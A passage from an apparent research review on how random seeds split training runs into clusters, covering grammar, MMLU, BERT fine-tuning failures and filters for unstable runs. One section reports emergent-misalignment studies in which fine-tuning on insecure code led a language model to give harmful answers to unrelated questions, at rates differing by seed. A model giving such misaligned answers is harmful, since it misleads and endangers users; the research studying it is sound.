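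With the same data and settings, seed 93 gave a sharp breakthrough and seed 205 gave a nearly straight line. The researchers picked these two out of 250 because they were the most extreme, so these seeds show how much the curves can differ rather than what is typical. The same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws. A curve looks like a breakthrough when one draw comes from the failing cluster and the next from the successful one.

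### When larger models succeed less often

Larger models are not always more likely to succeed. When the researchers widened a four-layer counting model, mean accuracy first fell and then rose again because the share of successful runs, here those scoring above 50%, fell and then recovered. The average score of the successful runs kept improving as the model widened.

For example, suppose 80% of narrow models succeed, with an average score of 70%, and 50% of wider ones succeed, with an average of 90%. If failing runs score 0%, the mean over all runs falls from 56% to 45% as width increases, even though successful runs score 20 points higher. A researcher who wants one good model could train several wide ones and keep the best, but one who can train only a single model would do better with a narrow one.

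In the counting task, the peak of failing runs disappeared at the greatest widths and depths, but moderate widening made success less likely. The researchers link this dip to competition between solutions, but they did not identify the solutions, so its cause remains unclear.

### Relearning how to answer multiple-choice questions

To look for clusters in a more realistic model, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with about half a billion weights. They tested it on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Because pretraining the model from scratch for every seed would have been very expensive, they gave random new weights to just the final attention layer and the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next word. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news articles and multiple-choice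 questions. They did this 80 times, with new random weights in those two layers each time.

The share of multiple-choice questions in the training mixture had a large effect on MMLU accuracy. At a 5% share, the runs scored near 0%. At 10%, they formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other much higher. Above 20%, all the runs scored around chance or better.

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses among them should score about 25%. A score near 0% means that the model usually fails to give a valid answer. The clusters therefore largely reflect whether a run learned the answer format, and to a much lesser extent how well the model understood the questions. The researchers also attribute the sudden improvements that others have seen on MMLU to learning the format.

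The MMLU clusters are quite different from the grammar or bracket clusters. The MMLU training mixture contained questions in the same format as the test, so a run near 0% had not learned part of its training task, whereas the bracket networks that counted brackets had learned all of theirs.

Reinitialising the top of a pretrained model also only approximates an independent run. All 80 runs inherited the same lower layers, and so most of what Qwen2.5 had learned in pretraining. Fully independent runs could differ in those layers too, which might produce more clusters or blur the ones seen here. Reinitialisation could also exaggerate the answer-format problem, because each model had to relearn how to turn its internal state into words.

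The results were similar for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is three times as large, with accuracy again forming two clusters. The budget allowed only 20 runs per mixture for this model, so the shapes of its distributions are less certain.

### Grammar rules at two depths

Zhao and colleagues also used question formation, the task in the 50-seed grammar study. They trained 80 runs per setting for 600,000 steps, twice as long as in that study. As before, they varied the share of centre-embedded sentences, which favour the hierarchical rule.

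In the experiment on depth, 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded. With three layers, the scores on the diagnostic set had one peak near 70%, and few runs reached 100%. With six layers, the scores had two peaks, as most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The six-layer models were more likely to apply one rule consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied.

The researchers conclude that three-layer models lack the capacity to learn either rule systematically. That is plausible, but a final score of 70% could also come from an unstable run, or from a model that applied different rules to different sentence types.

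The two peaks at six layers appeared without any filter for stability, perhaps because training for 600,000 steps gave runs that would have been unstable at 300,000 steps time to settle. The learning rate also fell more slowly over the longer training, which may have had its own effect. Some runs were still at 0% after 600,000 steps, so it is less likely that all the runs at 0% in the shorter experiment just needed more time to switch.

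When the researchers varied the training data, average accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80% once 10% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule. With that mixture, some runs scored 0% and others 80–100%. The mean therefore does not always change smoothly, although testing more closely spaced mixtures might have shown a gentler rise.

Even when all the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs learned the linear one. Zhao's team suggests that the sentences may not have been varied enough. The earlier study only partly supports this, because its models trained on very few sentence structures tended to follow neither rule consistently instead of settling at 0% accuracy.

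### Does all-or-nothing scoring create the peaks?

A common objection to claims of emergence is that all-or-nothing scoring can turn a small, smooth difference between models into a huge one. Suppose a model must get 40 digits right to earn any credit, and its errors are independent. A model that gets 90% of digits right will get about 1.5% of the sums right (0.9⁴⁰), while one at 99% per digit will get 67% and one at 99.9% will get 96%. A single broad group of models, with digit accuracies between 90% and 99.9%, could therefore have scores concentrated at both ends of the scale and look like two clusters.

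Zhao and colleagues replied by measuring loss instead of counting correct answers. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a digit or other symbol), and L, the loss on a token, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Their error score for a model f on a test set X is

error(f, X) = (1/|X|) Σ max L(f(x₀…xᵢ₋₁), xᵢ).

Here |X| is the number of test sequences, the sum is over those sequences, and the maximum is over the positions i in each one. The score is the model's worst mistake in each sequence, averaged over the test set.

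Scoring by loss removes the sharp boundary between right and wrong. If a model gives the correct value of a digit a probability of 0.55 and a wrong value 0.45, it answers correctly and its loss on that digit is 0.60. If the two probabilities are swapped, the whole sum is marked wrong, but the loss on that digit rises only to 0.80. If strict marking alone had created the two clusters, they should have merged when the runs were scored by loss.

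For addition, the clusters did not merge. At the model sizes where accuracy had two peaks, the error score usually had two as well. The same pattern appeared in the lowest probability that a model gave to any correct token in a sequence. Question formation also kept its separate peaks under a continuous loss, and the researchers report a significant result from Hartigan's dip test, a statistical test for more than one peak.

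The evidence from counting is weaker. The failing runs were more spread out under the error score than under accuracy. In the two-layer setting, where 25% of runs failed, they formed a wide bump on a long tail instead of a narrow second peak.

Marking answers only as right or wrong can hide clusters as well as create them. On MMLU, the runs trained on 5% multiple-choice questions all had low accuracy, but their loss, a continuous measure, fell into separate groups. A run that gives the right letter a probability of 0.2 and one that gives it 0.001 may both score 0%, even though the first is much closer to learning the format.

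The reply rules out the strongest form of the objection, but the choice of continuous measure still matters. The researchers used the loss on the worst token because, they say, errors are so rare that averaging over the whole sequence would obscure failures. This is a sensible way to measure whether a long answer is usable, but the result doesn't show that the runs would form two groups on every reasonable measure of their ability to add.

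### Training loss has a single peak

Zhao and colleagues plotted ordinary training loss for 80 seeds and found one smooth, nearly symmetric peak, while the loss on MMLU was irregularly clustered. If seeds simply produced good and bad language models, the training loss should also have been clustered. The researchers conclude that the clusters are linked to particular emergent abilities and are not just a result of ordinary variation in training.

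But training loss is an average over many tokens, most of which have nothing to do with multiple-choice answers. Two groups of runs could answer such questions completely differently and still have nearly the same average loss. The single peak is therefore good evidence that training loss can't be used to tell the clusters apart, but weaker evidence that the runs were otherwise alike.

### Repeated runs of larger models

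There is little evidence from large models. Most studies of models with more than a billion weights use three to eight seeds, and few use tests designed to distinguish between two rules. They show that the seed can still matter, but not whether large models generally form clusters.

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of repeated pretraining runs at several model sizes, though its models are small by current standards. It contains language models with 14 million to 410 million weights, trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy on general multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both were 410-million-weight models with sudden spikes in training loss.

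The runs could still give different answers. Agreement between seeds ended at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 means all answers match. The outlier rule was also badly suited to finding clusters, because it counted only runs more than two standard deviations from the mean as outliers. If ten runs split seven to three between two tight groups, the smaller group is only about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule would flag none of them.

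Van der Wal and colleagues mention another set of ten pretraining runs, of the 7-billion-weight model Llama 2, but the checkpoints from those runs are not public. Researchers often measure seed variation only in their smallest models. *ReScraper* (2026), for example, tests five seeds at 400 million weights and explains that pretraining is too costly to repeat at larger sizes.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion weights, trained with eight seeds, differed greatly in accuracy on several tests, even when every run saw the data in the same order. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, were fairly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% for three 3-billion-weight models. These averages don't show how much the effect of an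 extra stage of training varied with the seed. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so researchers have repeated it with several seeds on larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used three seeds to fine-tune a model to reason in Greek. The model has about 36 billion weights, of which about 4 billion are active for any one token.

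| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% |

The researchers think this looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation around a mean. Three runs are too few to establish that, but the low run often failed to follow the answer format, as did runs in the low MMLU cluster. All three runs reasoned in Greek, so the seed had almost no effect on the behaviour the training was mainly meant to change, although it had a large effect on accuracy.

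Other fine-tuning effects vary in size across seeds without any sign of two groups. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a 27-billion-weight model to answer in a different style also increased its rate of stereotyped answers. The three seeds gave increases of 1.241, 0.565 and 0.663 percentage points, and only the first was clearly distinguishable from zero. Testing the same checkpoint twice changed the result by 0.013 points, so noise from retesting is too small to explain the gap between seeds.

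The clearest case of one run behaving differently from the others comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, on insecure code, once with each of five seeds. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

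The instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 4.75% of the time with seed 0 and about 4.5% on average with seeds 1 to 3. With seed 4, the rate was only 0.12%, the same as for a comparison model trained on secure code. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the rate stayed at or below 0.75% for every seed.

One unusual run out of five is not enough to establish a second cluster, and seed 4 may have been partly affected. Its internal activity shifted further than the comparison model's in the direction that the researchers associate with misalignment. The effect might therefore vary continuously but show up in answers only beyond a certain point.

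Drake and Eberstadt left seed 4 out of a later experiment, in which they extracted that direction from each trained model and added it to another. Only one of that run's 251 coherent prose answers was misaligned, which was too few to estimate a direction. They disclose the exclusion, and their reason is sound. But the later result applies only to runs that became misaligned, so it can't show how often training produces such a run.

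Broader studies of emergent misalignment often have no repeated runs. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 training datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations. They acknowledge this limitation and say their uncertainty estimates don't cover variation between training runs. If some of those combinations behave like Drake and Eberstadt's, a model may appear resistant to misalignment only because of the seed used.

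## Are runs that fail in training a different case?

Yes. A failed run usually shows up in training loss or ID accuracy, and a better training recipe can often prevent it. An unstable run looks normal on both measures, so the usual reasons for excluding failed runs don't apply to it.

### Restarting BERT until it works

Researchers have discarded bad runs since BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, found that fine-tuning their larger model, which has 340 million weights, was sometimes unstable on small datasets. They fine-tuned it several times, changing the order of the data and the initial weights of the added classifier, and kept the run that did best on held-out examples.

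Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, did the same with 20 restarts for each small task, and called outlying runs that scored close to random guessing "degenerate". Such runs were rarer when BERT was fine-tuned on a large labelled dataset such as MNLI before the small task. With 5,000 training examples, the number of degenerate runs fell from five to one on a sentiment task and from two to none on a sentence-similarity task.

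Reporting only the best run hides how often training fails. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured the full spread in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* by fine-tuning the larger BERT model 2,100 times. They combined 25 sets of initial classifier weights with 25 data orders on each of three small tasks, and 15 sets with 15 orders on a larger fourth task.

On two of the small tasks, MRPC (recognising paraphrases) and RTE (recognising entailment), the scores for the best and worst seeds had two clear peaks. The lower peak consisted of failed runs, which did about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer.

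The added classifier has only 2,048 weights, but its initial values affected the result about as much as the data order did, and neither determined it alone. On RTE, the standard deviation was 6.9 points across all runs and still averaged 6.6 or 6.7 when one of the two was fixed.

The best RTE run scored 77.3%, compared with 70.0% for the best of Phang and colleagues' 20 restarts. The seven-point gain came from trying more seeds, but some of it is probably luck, because the best run was selected and scored on the same 277 examples.

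Dodge and colleagues also found that failed runs can often be identified early in training, so they recommend starting many runs and stopping the weakest. With enough computing time for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan they found was to start 41 and stop all but the top 11 after 30% of training.

### What made the runs fail?

Mosbach and colleagues tested two common explanations, again using the larger BERT. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned in pretraining as it learns a new task. But the failed runs had not learned the new task either. Their training loss stayed near 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the loss a model gets by giving each of two answers a 50% chance. The researchers concluded that the failure caused the forgetting.

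Too few training steps explained the failures better than small datasets, the other proposed explanation. Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and trained 25 seeds on each one. Many runs failed with the usual three passes through the data, but only one failed across all three datasets when training lasted as many steps as the full dataset would have required.

They traced the failures to vanishing gradients. Gradients determine how far and in which direction training moves each weight to reduce the loss. In failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers were tiny, so those layers barely learned.

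A detail of the original recipe made this more likely. The standard version of Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, multiplies the learning rate at step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

This factor is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth. BERT's original recipe left it out, which made the early steps three to seven times larger. Three passes through RTE take fewer than 500 steps, and the factor is still about 0.6 at the end, so the omission affected the whole run.

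Mosbach and colleagues restored the factor and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The table compares 25 seeds under each recipe, with CoLA's correlation score multiplied by 100.

| Task | Original recipe: mean (standard deviation) | Original recipe: best run | New recipe: mean (standard deviation) | New recipe: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.5 | 67.3 (2.7) | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 91.2 | 90.3 (0.8) | 91.7 |
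| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 64.6 | 62.1 (1.8) | 65.3 |

On CoLA, the mean rose by more than 16 points while the best score hardly changed. Six runs at 0 and nineteen at 60 would produce the original mean and standard deviation. The new recipe seems to have fixed the failing runs without improving the others much.

Successful runs with nearly the same training loss still varied somewhat, which Mosbach and colleagues attribute to differences in generalisation. On RTE, chance could account for much of this variation. The test has only 278 examples, so independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points. The standard deviation with the new recipe was 2.7 points.

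### Could the two CoLA groups be different strategies?

Juneja and colleagues suggest that a split between generalisation strategies could explain the two groups of CoLA scores that Mosbach and colleagues found. That explanation is unlikely for the failed runs. A model that gives every sentence the same answer scores zero on CoLA, and a better optimisation recipe nearly eliminated such scores. Mosbach and colleagues also compared a failed CoLA run with a successful one and found that the failed run had settled in a region of higher training loss. By contrast, both groups of runs that Juneja and colleagues found on MNLI had learned the task.

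Their own CoLA experiment can't settle this question. The one outlier among the 48 models had an average ID score and the best OOD score, unlike a failed run. The experiment also used the smaller BERT, for which Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability.

Neither paper tests the suggestion directly. One way to test it would be to fine-tune the larger BERT on CoLA hundreds of times with the original recipe, remove the runs whose training loss never fell, and check whether the remaining scores still have two peaks. If they did, a diagnostic set could show whether the two groups of runs follow different rules.

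### Failed runs in 2026

Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with ten seeds on each of six tasks. They followed published guidelines, including those of Mosbach and colleagues, but some runs still failed, and the standard deviation averaged 11.1 points. Some of the failed runs gave every input the same label, while others gave varied answers but had learned little.

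Bui and Wang attribute these failures to gradient cancellation. If a network answers "yes" to everything, the examples it gets right push it further towards "yes" and those it gets wrong push it towards "no". When the two pushes are about equal, the weights hardly change and the network keeps answering "yes". In one failed run, the gradients from right and wrong answers were at least partly opposed in 90% of training steps.

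The proposed remedy scales down the gradients from correctly answered examples by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during training. This reduced the average standard deviation to 1.4 points and raised mean accuracy from 78.7% to 85.8%. The gain was smaller for Llama-3.2-1B, a language model that already varied much less between seeds.

Larger models can fail too. *GRAIN* (Bui, Yao and Wang, 2026) fine-tuned four language models of 7 or 14 billion parameters with LoRA, using ten seeds. On a small set of medical questions, Mistral-7B averaged 46% with a standard deviation of 19 points, and one of the 14-billion-parameter models also had at least one failed run. The two Qwen models had no failed runs, and no model failed on school mathematics problems. A different way of combining gradients raised Mistral-7B's average to 67.6% and cut its standard deviation to 0.6 points.

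Failures also occur when researchers train a language model from scratch. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight seeds did not converge. Their perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text, were 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the rest. The researchers excluded the three based on perplexity alone, before calculating how interpretable any of the models were, so interpretability could not influence which runs they kept. They still listed all eight in their results.

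### What three to five seeds can show

Sumit and colleagues studied distillation, in which a small model learns partly by imitating a larger one, called the teacher. Their small model had 1.5 billion weights and had to choose which software function would fulfil a user's request, usually in healthcare. It chose from two to four options, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. These are the results for six of their eight training methods on 111 test requests:

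| Training method | Accuracy of each run (%) |
|---|---|
| no teacher | 87.4, 85.6, 85.6, 83.8, 77.5, 75.7 |
| imitate the teacher throughout | 82.0, 81.1, 62.2, 48.7, 31.5 |
| imitate the teacher only where it is right | 86.5, 83.8, 0.9 |
| treat paraphrases alike, no teacher | 85.6, 82.9, 80.2, 77.5, 52.3 |
| start imitating the teacher in the fifth pass | 85.6, 83.8, 81.1, 79.3 |
| learn only how the teacher ranks the options | 84.7, 83.8, 77.5, 77.5 |

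Sumit and colleagues call a run collapsed if it scores below 55%, and describe the three methods with collapsed runs as bimodal. The evidence for two peaks is weak. Under constant imitation of the teacher, the five scores are spread out between 31.5% and 82.0%, and a run at 62.2% counts as normal only because of where the researchers put the cut-off. Two of the collapsed runs also scored clearly above chance, so they had learned part of the task and would not count as failed under Mosbach and colleagues' definition.

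Even so, excluding a single run can change the ranking in the table. The method that imitates the teacher only where the teacher is right has the lowest mean of all eight methods, at 57.1%. Without the run at 0.9%, its mean would be 85.2%, the highest. Sumit and colleagues dropped no runs. Someone choosing a training method needs to know both that this method can work very well and that one of its three runs produced a useless model.

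A single collapse shows that a method can collapse, but a handful of seeds gives almost no information about how often it does. Two collapses in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85% (95% confidence interval). Seeing no collapses in a few runs is also weak evidence that a method is stable. If between a fifth and a third of runs collapse, four seeds will all look normal 20–41% of the time, rather than the 30–50% that Sumit and colleagues estimate. The two methods they recommend, which are the last two in the table, had only four seeds each.

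Small samples also measure ordinary variation poorly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a standard deviation of 4.4 points across their three Greek-reasoning runs, but the 95% interval for that standard deviation ran from 2.3 to 27.7. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per method to detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2. The interval assumes a single bell-shaped distribution, which would be wrong if some runs collapse.

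### Problems that ordinary measures miss

If a run has not learned the training task, its OOD score can't show which of two rules it learned. Researchers can also identify such a run without OOD results, so excluding it doesn't directly select for the pattern they hope to find. Anyone who wanted to use the model would notice the problem on an ordinary test and retrain it.

Unstable runs differ from runs that fail in training. In Qin and colleagues' grammar experiments, all the models had nearly the same training loss and in-distribution accuracy, so a filter for failed runs would have removed none of them. Dodge and colleagues' method of stopping weak runs early would not have helped either, because it ranks runs by their in-distribution scores.

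The remedies differ too. Changing the optimiser or the length of training often helps failed runs, even with the same data. The clearest way to get the grammar models to settle on one rule was to change the training sentences to favour that rule.

Poor generalisation can be just as hard to see in runs not classified as unstable. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on facts about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the OOD test mixed the two groups.

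The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, and the median ID accuracy after fine-tuning was 89%. OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Choosing models by pretraining loss would not have helped much, since only 2 of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best. Yang and Park recorded each run's highest OOD accuracy during fine-tuning, so their scores can't be used to tell whether accuracy fluctuated during any run.

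The hidden problem showed up in ID accuracy when they limited how much fine-tuning could change the model's internal picture of the cities. Many models could no longer learn even the ID task well. ID accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%, and models with higher ID accuracy also tended to have higher OOD accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning had changed poor internal pictures enough to fit the training examples, which is why those models' ID scores had looked good.

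## Should unstable runs be excluded?

Unstable runs should stay in the total, but analysing them separately is useful. The stable runs alone can show which solutions training settles on. But a percentage calculated from only those runs poorly predicts what the next run will do, and filtering out unstable runs can create a gap between two groups of scores where none existed.

### The case for separating them

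Qin and colleagues suggest that errors may follow a single bell-shaped distribution only among runs that have learned the same solution. If so, researchers have to sort runs by solution before measuring how much they vary. A run that keeps changing its behaviour can't be sorted this way because it has no fixed solution, and its final score depends on when training stopped.

Here is an invented example in which researchers train the same model with 50 seeds on each of two training sets:

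| Training set | Settled on the hierarchical rule | Settled on the linear rule | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| B | 36 | 9 | 5 |

Suppose the settled runs score exactly 100% or 0%, and the unstable runs' final scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between the two. In a chart of A's scores with ten bars, each ten points wide, the unstable runs add an average of 2.5 runs to every bar. The lowest bar then has about 7.5 runs, only five of which have settled on the linear rule. There is a better than even chance that at least one of the eight middle bars has five or more runs, so the linear peak would be easy to miss. Without the unstable runs, the chart shows five runs at 0%, 20 at 100% and none in between.

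For B, the unstable runs add only half a run to each bar, and both peaks are obvious with or without them. So exclusion makes a visible difference only when a large share of the runs are unstable or one of the peaks is small.

Averaging each run's last few checkpoints is not a substitute for excluding unstable runs. It makes the score depend less on the exact stopping point, but a run that alternates between 0% and 100% would then score about 50%, between the two modes.

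The argument is also weaker for models whose differences between seeds don't depend much on when training stops. When Zhou and colleagues picked each BERT run's best checkpoint using part of the HANS test, the spread between seeds on the rest of the test barely fell.

### How exclusion changes the percentages

If we exclude the unstable runs, 80% of runs learned the hierarchical rule in both A (20 of 25) and B (36 of 45). If we include all 50 runs of each, the figures are 40% for A and 72% for B.

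The share of all runs that settle on a given rule is the share that settle at all, multiplied by the share of those that settle on that rule. This is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for training set A and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for training set B. Only the first factor differs, so a researcher who looks only at stable runs would conclude that the choice of training set makes no difference.

Excluding unstable runs can even reverse the ranking of training sets. Suppose a third training set, C, produces ten hierarchical runs, no linear runs and 40 unstable runs. C ranks first of the three if only stable runs count, since all ten follow the hierarchical rule, but last if all 50 runs count, since 20% do.

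This could easily happen in practice, because the training data affects how many runs are stable. In Qin and colleagues' experiments on the variety of sentence structures, training was unstable when the copied statements had between five and 20 distinct syntax trees, and reliably stable with 50 or more. Filtering by stability would therefore remove many runs at ten trees and few at 50. The researchers also used the same 50 seeds for every training set, so results can be compared seed by seed, but excluding unstable runs would leave each training set with a different selection of seeds.

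The 80% is therefore not a success rate for training. It shows only how the settled runs divided between the two rules.

### Can a stability filter create two peaks?

Total variation (TV) and final accuracy are calculated from the same accuracy curve, so they are partly related by construction. We can see how large this effect could be by considering a hypothetical population of networks that have learned no rule. Each network has a fixed probability p of answering any diagnostic sentence correctly, and its answers are independent across checkpoints. The values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so there are no clusters.

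These networks' scores still change a little between checkpoints, by luck. With m sentences in the diagnostic set, the expected TV is about

2 √( p(1 − p) / (πm) ).

For 1,000 sentences this is 0.018 when p is 0.5, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Plotting TV against final accuracy would therefore give a horseshoe, even though no network has committed to anything. Removing the networks with the highest TV would also leave two groups of scores:

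| Highest TV allowed | Scores that remain | Share of networks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | below 9% or above 91% | 17% |
| 0.015 | below 23% or above 77% | 46% |
| 0.02 | all scores | 100% |

The strictest of these filters turns an even spread of accuracies into two narrow peaks, so two peaks after filtering are not enough to show that runs have learned two different rules.

The grammar results are probably not just an effect of this kind. This kind of luck changes accuracy by less than two percentage points per checkpoint on average, while Qin and colleagues describe "massive swings". More importantly, a real network can stay steady at an intermediate score, as the memorising grammar models and the first-symbol bracket networks did.

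A stability filter would have kept such runs if the mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching sentences had produced them. Their absence is therefore evidence that the runs trained on these mixtures settled on one rule or the other, though runs trained on other data may not.

Trying several cut-offs would help to tell real clusters from an effect of the filter. In the imaginary population, the gap narrows steadily as the cut-off becomes less strict. If the runs had settled on two separate solutions, the gap should stay about the same width until the filter lets in runs with large swings. Qin and colleagues don't give a cut-off, but their plots show every run's TV and final accuracy, so readers can try different ones by eye.

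### Unfinished runs

An unstable run might have settled if training had lasted longer. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients lived longer than the study lasted. Statisticians call such observations censored. Excluding these patients would make survival times look too short, because the patients who live longest are the most likely to be missing.

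A run that is still swinging after 300,000 steps is censored in the same way, since we know only that it needs more than 300,000 steps to settle, if it ever does. Excluding such runs biases the results toward whichever rule networks settle on sooner. Suppose that 20 of 50 runs settle on the linear rule early in training and the other 30 will eventually settle on the hierarchical rule, but only 12 of them do so before training stops. Then 12 of the 32 stable runs, or 37.5%, follow the hierarchical rule. With enough training, 30 of the 50 runs, or 60%, would follow it.

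Networks can take longer to settle on one rule than another. Li and colleagues found that their bracket networks could settle on counting while still learning the training task, but generally took longer to settle on nesting, often long after they had mastered that task. The grammar models trained on the original data also started with the simpler rule.

Li and colleagues' work also shows how censored runs can be left out of a result. One of their plots compares the number of training examples the bracket networks needed to master familiar strings with the number they needed to settle on a rule for unfamiliar ones. It omits the 47% of networks that never met the criterion for settling. That is reasonable, since they have no settling time to plot, but an average taken from the plot would make settling look faster than it is. Some of these networks may also have had little time to settle, because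 training used a million examples and the last networks to master the familiar strings did so only after about 900,000.

Even without knowing how the unstable runs would end up, we can calculate the possible range for the eventual share of runs that follow the hierarchical rule. If settled runs stay settled, the share in A could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, because 20 runs have settled on the hierarchical rule and 25 are undecided. In B, the range is 72% to 82%. The 80% from the stable runs falls within both ranges, but it is a good estimate of the eventual share only if the unstable runs would divide between the rules as the stable runs did. That assumption matters a great deal for A because its range is so wide.

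Longer training is the obvious way to find out whether unstable runs would settle, though it could also change the accuracy of some runs that look settled at 0%. If the learning rate falls to zero by the last step, the weights stop changing and accuracy stops swinging, but the final score may only reflect where in the swing the run happened to stop.

### Stable runs and committed runs

A stability filter and a filter for committed runs can give very different results. The table applies Qin and colleagues' limits for commitment (above 95% or below 5%) and a strict limit on TV to some imaginary runs:

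| Run | Filter for low TV | Filter for commitment |
|---|---|---|
| reaches 99% early and stays there | keeps it | keeps it |
| stays at 55% throughout | keeps it | removes it |
| swings throughout and happens to end at 97% | removes it | keeps it |
| swings for the first half, then stays at 99% | removes it | keeps it |
| swings throughout and ends at 60% | removes it | removes it |

The commitment filter is the riskier choice for testing whether runs form two clusters, because it would leave two peaks in almost any set of scores that reaches both ends of the scale.

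Excluding networks that learned neither table would discard about 93% of the 10,000 networks trained on the overlap of two arithmetic tables, and make it look as if networks nearly always find one of the expected solutions. A stability filter would keep many of the networks in that 93%, because their answers had stopped changing.

A threshold that suits one task may not suit another. Li and colleagues used looser limits of 20% and 80% for their bracket networks, because the upper peak, made up of networks that learned nesting, was near 90%. The limits from the grammar experiments would have classed many of these networks as uncommitted, but all of the many counting networks at 0% as committed.

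### Do the clusters appear without exclusion?

Two later studies trained models to form questions and found clusters. Neither study mentions a stability filter in its main text or appendices. The table also includes the bracket networks.

| Study | Task | Runs | Evaluated after | Removal of unstable runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | questions | 50 per training set | 300,000 steps | needed to see two clear peaks | stable runs near 0% or 100% |
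| Zhao and colleagues, six layers | questions | 80 per setting | 600,000 steps | none described | peaks near 0% and 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues, three layers | questions | 80 per setting | 600,000 steps | none described | one peak near 70% |
| Li and colleagues | questions | 79 | 300,000 steps | none described | a low-scoring and a high-scoring cluster |
| Li and colleagues | brackets | 270 | 1 million examples | none from the distribution of scores | peaks near 0% and 90%, with many scores in between |

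The six-layer result from Zhao and colleagues is the strongest evidence that exclusion isn't always necessary. One of their training mixtures had 90% centre-embedded and 10% right-branching statements. Qin and colleagues report stable runs at both 0% and 100% accuracy for the same mixture.

The extra training may have given more runs time to settle. If so, training for longer can reveal the same two groups without removing any runs, which is better when there is enough computing time. But the paper reports only final scores for these models, so we can't tell how many runs were still unstable. A few unstable runs would not have hidden two large peaks, as B shows.

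The evidence from Li and colleagues is harder to interpret. Their 79 models were evaluated at the same point in training as Qin's, so extra training can't explain why they formed clusters even though no unstable runs were excluded. But the clusters come from a t-SNE map, which can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and the models in a cluster don't need to score close to 0% or 100%. Li and colleagues say only that one cluster has low OOD accuracy and the other has high OOD accuracy.

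They also scored the models differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Qin and colleagues counted correct answers, while Li and colleagues averaged the probability that a model gave to the main auxiliary as the first word of the question. A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.6 for every sentence scores 60% on this second measure, but it would get every sentence right if it always chose the most likely word.

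How the 79 models were chosen could also matter. The appendix describes them all as "distinct" and as having perfect ID accuracy, but doesn't give the total number trained. Selecting for perfect ID accuracy should make little difference on this task, since all of Qin's models reached it, including the unstable ones.

Reporting stability would help even when no runs are excluded, as the three-layer models show. A stability filter would leave their peak near 70% in place if the models steadily handled some kinds of sentence and not others, but it would remove most of the runs if their accuracy was still fluctuating.

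A direct test would be to train one set of models for 600,000 steps with a constant learning rate, save checkpoints throughout, and plot the scores at 300,000 and 600,000 steps, with and without the runs that were unstable at 300,000. This would show whether the unstable runs later join one of the two existing groups.

### Selecting runs by ID accuracy

Selecting runs by ID accuracy alone avoids a stability filter's dependence on OOD results, and it works well for excluding failed runs. But it is not a neutral way to choose among runs that have learned the training task, because those with the best ID scores can do worse than others on OOD data.

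Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, tested this on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images in which a network has to detect tumours. The OOD images come from a different hospital. The researchers took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and saving the result after each of ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 classifiers.

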